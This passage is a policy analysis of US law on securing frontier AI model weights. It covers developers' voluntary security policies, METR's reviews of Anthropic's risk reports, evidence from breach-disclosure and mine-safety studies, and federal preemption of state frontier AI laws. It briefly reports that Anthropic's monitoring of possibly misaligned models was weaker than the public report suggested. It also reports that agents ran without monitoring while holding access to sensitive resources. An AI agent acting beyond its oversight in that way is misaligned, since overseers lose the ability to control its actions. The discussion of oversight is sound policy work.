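Some in the industry have opposed binding duties, as Andreessen Horowitz did over SB 1047, but the developers themselves have moved toward regulation. OpenAI now wants governments to require frontier developers to secure their systems, and a draft bill from Anthropic leaked in the fall of 2026. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) described the draft as a reworked FRONTIER Act, tougher than the original on some points and softer on others. So the companies and their critics now disagree less about whether to have a federal law than about who should decide what counts as enough.

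### What developers promised when they could choose

Leading developers published safety policies before any law required them to. The versions in force when Governor Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025 show what level of security companies promise when they choose it themselves.

| Developer and document | What it said about protecting weights |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy* | Its most capable models needed defenses against criminals, corporate spies and most insiders, but not against states that targeted the company specifically |
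| Google DeepMind, *Frontier Safety Framework* | It recommended RAND's SL2 for models that could give serious help with biological or cyber attacks, and up to SL4 for models that could automate AI research |
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* | It listed kinds of controls, such as access management and layered defenses, but set no RAND level |
| xAI, *Risk Management Framework* | Its security was enough to stop a motivated attacker who did not work for a state |

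The theft in the example would probably not have broken any of these promises. Anthropic and xAI excluded such an attacker from theirs. SL2 is not meant to stop an intelligence service, and Google DeepMind reserved SL4 for models more capable than those that existed then. OpenAI's list included no measure of success. The national security argument for protecting weights is mostly about foreign spies, and none of the four companies had promised to stop a determined spy from stealing its existing models.

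This was defensible because RAND had found that no company could yet withstand attacks by the most capable states, and a company that promised to do so would now be breaking the law in California. But a disclosure law cannot close the gap between the security a company can honestly promise and the security the country needs.

The documents also show that a company can easily lower its own standard. In May 2025, about a week before announcing that a new model required its stricter security standard, Anthropic narrowed that standard so that it no longer covered theft by insiders who had, or could request, access to the systems that process the model's weights. Those insiders are best placed to steal the weights. OpenAI's policy allowed the company to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided OpenAI publicly acknowledged the change.

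SB 53 would permit both kinds of change as long as the company published and justified them within 30 days. Public disclosure of the policy let outsiders spot Anthropic's change, but they could not reverse it.

Companies continue to revise these policies. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) records new thresholds since the previous report for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. Such thresholds determine when a company considers stronger safeguards necessary, though the new ones are not necessarily weaker. The part of the report on misaligned models discusses weight security in less than a page.

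### What could outsiders verify?

Anthropic lets outsiders examine its safety claims more closely than any state law requires, so it is a favorable test case for voluntary openness. The evaluation group METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports several times. These reviews covered misaligned models and automated research, not theft, but they show what an outsider can learn from a company's own account of its safeguards.

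Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published METR's findings on October 20 in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the August report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low, as Anthropic claimed, but they based this mainly on the models' limited abilities and less on the company's safeguards.

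The most telling evidence for this debate comes from examples that Anthropic included in the internal version of the report but left out of the public one. After reading them, Jurkovic and colleagues thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so anyone who relied on the public version would have been too optimistic. Nothing suggests that Anthropic redacted the examples to create that impression, and it may have had good reasons, but the effect on readers is the same. A company would likely have to redact even more from a description of how it secures its model weights.

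METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published two weeks later, was based on much fuller access, including private data. It agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR's earlier *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the section in the February report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk.

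METR had fuller access, but it could not publish most of the evidence it found most informative. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted this evidence, with the stated aim of keeping out information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its overall conclusions and describe what was missing, which is useful, but the public has to trust METR's judgment instead of checking the evidence.

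Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argued that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic, which can withdraw whatever authority it has given METR. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research center that also hosts some of those employees. Anthropic has compared its embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, but the comparison fails at an important point because a bank cannot remove its supervisors.

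METR's findings weaken the criticism that it isn't independent, since a captured reviewer would probably not have written that a report failed to support its own conclusion. Its lack of authority is harder to dispute, because METR could say publicly that it thought the monitoring was weak but could not order Anthropic to fix it.

Voluntary openness has still revealed information that a minimal disclosure would omit. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* highlights a section of the August report on agents that had run without monitoring or restrictions while having access to sensitive resources. SB 53 requires only summaries of a company's risk assessments, so a less forthcoming company could have left that episode out.

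### A break-in outside the framework

An attacker can learn useful things without accessing the model weights. For example, hackers who enter a developer's business systems through a supplier's software could read salary records and internal messages.

The security clauses in the state laws require a developer to describe only how it secures unreleased weights, so the company could have kept all its promises about weight security and still suffered this break-in. None of the three laws would require it to report the intrusion to the state as a critical safety incident.

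Business systems also matter to the security of the models. Messages stored on them might describe research ideas that would help a rival build its own models, and salary records could help a foreign intelligence service decide which employees to approach with money. A binding standard that covered only the servers holding model weights would miss these systems, as the disclosure laws do.

### Evidence from other industries

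No study has measured whether disclosure laws make AI developers more secure, and the laws are too new to study. Research on other industries offers some guidance.

The closest parallel is the laws that require companies to tell customers when their personal data is stolen. In *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?*, Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011) used Federal Trade Commission data from 2002 to 2009 and the different times at which states passed these laws to estimate their effect. They estimated that the laws reduced identity theft caused by breaches by 6.1 percent on average. Some of that reduction may have come from customers protecting themselves after a warning, so companies' security may have improved less than the figure suggests.

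Disclosure also seems to have made American mines safer. After 2010, mine owners with publicly traded securities had to include their safety records in their financial reports, although the records were already public elsewhere. *The Real Effects of Mandated Information on Social Responsibility in Financial Reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2017) compared their mines with mines whose owners did not have to do this. Safety citations fell by 11 percent and injuries by 13 percent, while productivity fell by about 0.9 percent.

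Both findings support disclosure, but of a different kind from what the state AI laws require. The companies had to report what had gone wrong, and government inspectors had written the mines' citations. A frontier AI framework mostly contains a company's plans. The studies are therefore better evidence for requiring developers to report every theft than for requiring them to publish a policy.

Disclosure works when someone who reads the information can punish the company, which is another reason to expect less from it in AI. A customer whose bank loses her data may change banks, and investors may sell shares in a dangerous mine. A chatbot user loses nothing directly when a foreign government copies the model, so she has little reason to leave. Much of the harm from stolen weights would fall on people who are not customers.

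The evidence on mandatory rules is also mixed. *Proactive Versus Reactive Security Investments in the Healthcare Sector* (Kwon and Johnson, 2014) found that health care organizations that invested in security before a breach had fewer failures later. The benefit was smaller when regulation had pushed them to invest. Companies that invest only to comply may buy whatever satisfies the rule.

Many state breach laws exempt encrypted data, which gives hospitals a legal reason to encrypt. But *Encryption and the Loss of Patient Data* (Miller and Tucker, 2011) found no sign that hospitals with encryption software had fewer publicized data losses. Losses from insider fraud and missing equipment rose. Encryption does little against an employee who already has the password, and hospitals may have become careless because they felt protected. A rule that required AI developers only to encrypt their weights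 could fail for the same reasons.

These results are stronger evidence against badly designed standards than against having a standard at all. None of the percentages applies directly to frontier developers, because hospitals and mines face fraudsters and accidents, while a frontier developer may face an intelligence service that studies its defenses for months.

### Where a promise is not enough

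Disclosure and binding rules suit different parts of the problem. The FRONTIER Act would require developers to report every theft of weights, which is a disclosure duty that would burden an honest company very little. These reports would also supply the evidence that supporters of disclosure want to wait for. Sending complete frameworks to an agency would solve much of the redaction problem without helping attackers, as long as the agency could keep the frameworks secure.

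There is little reason to delay a binding standard for basic controls, since experts broadly agree on what the lower security levels should include. If a company falls short of those levels, the public gains nothing from its disclosing that. A legal minimum would also protect careful companies from competitors that save money by neglecting security.

Foreign intelligence services are the hardest attackers for either disclosure or a binding standard to address. Companies have been reluctant to promise that they can stop these services, and a law cannot make a company do what is not yet possible. A standard could still make an attack harder. In the example, the foreign service needed to recruit only one engineer. If the law had required two people to approve any copying of the weights, the service would have had to recruit a second person, and either of them might have reported the attempt.

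## Should federal law replace state law on AI security?

Congress can override, or preempt, state law on subjects it regulates, and several of the main federal AI proposals since 2025 would do so. The immediate loss for security would be modest, because the laws of California, New York and Illinois set no minimum level of protection. The loss would be greater if Congress also barred states from setting one later.

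### The failed attempts of 2025

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill with a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, it would have broadly stopped states from enforcing laws that "limit," "restrict," or "regulate" AI models. Senators considered cutting the moratorium to five years, then voted 99–1 in July to remove it. None of the three frontier laws was in force yet, but the moratorium would almost certainly have suspended all three security clauses, because a duty to publish and follow a security plan regulates AI models. The moratorium included no federal security duty to replace them.

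Supporters tried again that December through the defense bill, but negotiators left the proposal out.

### The December order and the courts

President Trump signed an executive order on state AI laws on December 11, 2025. A president cannot repeal a state law, so the order relies on pressure and lawsuits. It directed the attorney general to create an AI Litigation Task Force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. The Commerce Department had to list burdensome state laws, including any that force developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. States with laws on the list could lose some federal broadband money. The order also called for a national standard, and *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations* (Mitchell, 2026) presented the draft Great American AI Act as a response to that call.

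The three security clauses survive the order unless a court strikes them down. As of early December 2026, no lawsuit against any of the three frontier laws appears to be public. The most likely plaintiffs have little desire to sue, since Anthropic endorsed California's law and OpenAI has asked the state to strengthen it.

A challenger could argue that California is in effect setting security policy for servers in other states. The Constitution limits how far a state may burden interstate commerce, even when Congress has not acted. But in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to California's ban on pork from tightly confined pigs, even though most of the farms were elsewhere.

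The First Amendment argument is more serious. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court found that California had probably violated free speech by making social media companies report how they define and handle content such as hate speech. A law requiring AI developers to describe their access controls should be easier to defend, because those descriptions are more factual and less politically charged. A binding security standard that required developers to install the controls would hardly involve speech, so it may be safer in court than a disclosure law.

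Opponents could also argue that defending against foreign spies is the federal government's job. In 2003 the Supreme Court struck down a California law on Holocaust-era insurance because it interfered with the president's diplomacy. The argument would be weaker against the clauses on model weights, because they cover all intruders and do not single out any country.

### The three-year freeze in the June draft

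Section 121 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *The Great American AI Act* (2026) would have prevented states from passing, keeping or enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. The draft defined development as what a developer does with a model before deploying it, including training and testing. It would still have allowed state laws on activities "occurring upon or after the deployment" of a model.

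This would have prevented a state from using its security clauses to make a company follow its own plan for guarding a model's weights during training. After launch, the state could have argued that guarding the weights, which would usually still be unreleased, was a post-deployment activity. The weights would therefore have lacked state protection before launch, when only the developer had the model and a thief would gain the biggest head start.

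Even that partial survival was doubtful. The Future of Privacy Forum expected the clause to affect the three frontier laws most, and noted that many state laws do not neatly separate development from deployment. But the draft would also have put similar duties into federal law. Zweifel-Keegan wrote in *A view from DC* that it would "nationalize the model that is being hammered out in the states".

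Unless Congress renewed it, the freeze would have ended after three years, and the state laws could have applied again. The draft's system of outside assessments would have expired on the same day. Since developers would have had a year to hire an assessor, the system might have operated for only about two years.

### What the FRONTIER Act would leave to the states

The July bill replaced the freeze with a narrower but permanent clause. Section 9 of the U.S. House text would bar states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers related to disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits, or incident reports. The clause on incident reports mentions theft of model weights.

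The word "new" makes it unclear whether the existing state laws would survive:

- If it means obligations enacted after the federal act, all three laws survive, because governors had signed them by July 2026.
- If it means obligations that take effect after the federal act, California's survives, but New York's and Illinois's might not, depending on the date.
- If it means obligations beyond those in the federal act, a state could still require a basic description of weight security. New York's demand for "detail" might fall.

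The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan says the clause is "aimed at" the three existing laws, so the sponsors evidently want to displace them. But *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a commentary on the bill, describes the clause as stopping states "from passing new laws". A court could read the clause either way, and Congress could settle the question by naming the laws in the text.

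If a court sided with the sponsors, California, New York and Illinois could no longer require a developer to publish its security practices or report an incident to the state, and Illinois would lose its audit requirement. The duty to follow a framework might survive, but it would have little effect without the duty to publish one. California's and Illinois's whistleblower protections would probably remain, because Section 9 covers disclosures by developers, not by their employees.

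Section 9 would stop states from requiring disclosures, audits or incident reports about developers' security, but it does not mention a simple duty to protect weights. States might therefore still be able to mandate specific security measures. For example, a state could apparently require two people to approve any copying of the weights.

States would find it difficult to enforce such a rule. The bill would stop them from requiring anyone other than the developer to verify compliance with rules on catastrophic risk, which seems to prevent routine state inspections. Developers could also argue that a state rule conflicts with the federal minimum requirements for frameworks, which must address weight security.

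General state laws would still apply if they did not target AI developers. California's pending suit against OpenAI could probably continue because it relies on consumer protection and public nuisance law. A hospital attacked with a stolen model could also try to sue the developer for negligence.

### The role of state attorneys general

The FRONTIER Act would let every state attorney general help enforce the federal rules. Those who opted in would receive incident reports and the assessments of very large developers, and could ask the Under Secretary to review redactions they considered too broad. They could also sue for the federal penalties and for court orders requiring compliance. Alabama, for example, has no frontier AI law but could sue a developer for violating the developer's own security framework.

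Federal lawsuits would take priority over state ones. A state would normally have to notify the U.S. attorney general before suing, and the attorney general could join the case. A state could not sue a company that the federal government had already sued over the same violation. If the federal government sued later, the state's case would pause and could resume only if a court dismissed the federal case without deciding the merits.

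Letting state attorneys general enforce the federal requirements could produce more enforcement than the current system, in which only three states have frontier laws. But the Under Secretary, a federal official, would write those requirements. If the minimum requirements for securing model weights were weak, the states could not use this power to demand more.

### The gap before federal duties begin

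Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) objected to the timing of the FRONTIER Act, pointing out in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the limits on state law would apply immediately, while the market for outside assessors would take years to build. ARI also criticized the lack of an expiration date and warned that loose drafting could affect state laws protecting patients and consumers.

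The gap would also affect the security of model weights. If Section 9 displaced California's law immediately, developers could go a year without a general legal duty to follow a security plan, until the federal framework duty began. For the first six months, before the federal reporting system was due, they might also not have to report a theft to any state or federal AI regulator.

Congress could easily close this gap by keeping each state duty in force until its federal replacement took effect. Another danger is that the federal version "might not survive review". *Congress moves at tech pace* raised this concern and called displacing the state laws in those circumstances "a bold bet".

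Public Knowledge, a technology policy advocacy group, opposed the June draft because it would have blocked even light state transparency rules. The group endorsed the bill after the sponsors narrowed the clause on state law, according to Capitol Releases. Trahan has since revised the bill again.

### The Senate negotiators' draft

The bill that Senators Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar were negotiating would also override state AI laws, as Stan reported in September. No text was public, so outsiders could not tell whether it would displace all state AI laws or only those on catastrophic risk. Either version would probably end the three security clauses, and the federal duty of care that would replace them might not cover theft of model weights.

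Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, called the bill the most likely route to action in 2026 but expected a "rocky road". The talks had stalled by September 29, according to Everett and Gold (2026) in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*. Cruz said any committee vote would have to wait for the lame-duck session, the weeks between the November election and the start of the new Congress in January.

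| Proposal | Stage and date | Would the California, New York and Illinois security clauses survive? |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-year moratorium | Senate removed it, July 2025 | No |
| Override in the defense bill | Negotiators left it out, December 2025 | Probably not |
| Executive order | Signed December 11, 2025 | Yes, unless a court strikes them down |
| Great American AI Act draft | Released June 4, 2026 | Not before a model's deployment, for three years; possibly afterward |
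| FRONTIER Act | Introduced July 23, 2026 | Probably not, if courts accept the sponsors' reading; a state could perhaps still mandate protection directly |
| Senate negotiators' draft | Talks stalled, September 29, 2026 | Probably not |

### The case for federal rules on security

Foreign intelligence services are the hardest attackers to stop, and defending against them is mainly a federal job. A state official without access to the NSA's classified information would struggle to judge whether a company's defenses were good enough to stop them.

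Federal agencies have secret intelligence about foreign attackers, which is a strong reason for one of them to write the standard. It is a weaker reason to stop states from enforcing one, because a state official can see that a company skipped a promised access review without that intelligence. New York already regulates banks' cybersecurity, even though foreign states attack banks too.

The sponsors' main argument is uniformity. Representative Scott Peters, a California Democrat, praised the FRONTIER Act for offering uniform standards "instead of a fifty-state patchwork" (Capitol Releases). Current state laws do not impose conflicting technical rules, because their security clauses are nearly identical and each company chooses its own controls. Such conflicts would be a problem, because a developer cannot easily guard the same weights one way for California and another for New York.

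Separate incident reports could also distract staff during an emergency, since engineers trying to remove an intruder might have to help answer questions from three agencies at once. This burden is small today, though it would grow if more states adopted different rules. One report sent to all three agencies within the 72 hours that New York and Illinois allow should also meet California's longer deadline, and companies generally have to report a theft of model weights only after someone is hurt.

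Each agency that receives a report is another place a spy could steal it from. The FRONTIER Act would not necessarily reduce this risk. If every state attorney general opted in, 50 state offices could receive reports on stolen weights, compared with the three states that collect incident reports under current law.

### The case for keeping state law

California's is the only one of these frontier laws with security duties already in force. Congress has considered many replacements but enacted none, and the executive branch has dropped the two measures that dealt directly with model weights. If Congress overrode state law and then failed to fund the new federal office, developers might face little oversight.

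States can also act after an incident while Congress is still debating. In announcing its suit against OpenAI, the California Attorney General's Office said the public "should not be forced to bear the cost of protecting themselves" from the company's experiments. The suit shows that a state can move within months, though California brought it under general laws, so it is not evidence that the frontier law works.

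Replacing state laws with a weak federal one could also reduce protection. The FRONTIER Act is weaker than California's law on whistleblowers and false statements, and the June draft gave developers more time to report incidents than New York and Illinois do. But both federal texts would require developers to report thefts even if nobody is hurt, so keeping only the state rules would be worse on that point.

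The chance to strengthen their rules later is the most valuable thing states could lose. New York's office might define "detail" more strictly, or California might start requiring reports of every theft. The FRONTIER Act would block either change if a court treated it as a new obligation.

### A federal floor

Congress could instead set a minimum standard and let states go further. Federal health privacy law, for example, generally leaves stricter state privacy laws in place. The advocacy groups that wrote to Senate leaders in September favored this approach.

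A federal floor works better for security controls than for most other kinds of regulation, because a stronger defense usually satisfies a weaker requirement. If federal law required RAND's SL2 and New York required SL3, a company at SL3 would comply with both. But New York would in practice set the level for the whole country, since a company would protect the same weights to the same standard everywhere. A state could also choose controls that work badly or that conflict with federal advice based on classified intelligence.

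Disclosure is harder to fit into this arrangement. If a state required a company to publish details that a federal agency wanted kept secret, the company could not satisfy both. Congress could set a single national rule on what must stay confidential and still let states require stronger protection.

Incident reports could go through one federal system that shared them with the states. California law already allows the state's Office of Emergency Services to designate a federal reporting rule that is at least roughly as strict as California's. A developer that chooses to follow the designated rule then satisfies the state's requirement. Congress could therefore remove much of the duplication without preempting California's law.

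A federal minimum that states could exceed would be harder to pass because developers would have less reason to support it. Relief from state law is one of the main benefits a federal bill can offer them in return for new duties. A compromise could preempt state law only on subjects where a federal security standard was already in force, and restore the states' powers if the federal government stopped enforcing that standard.
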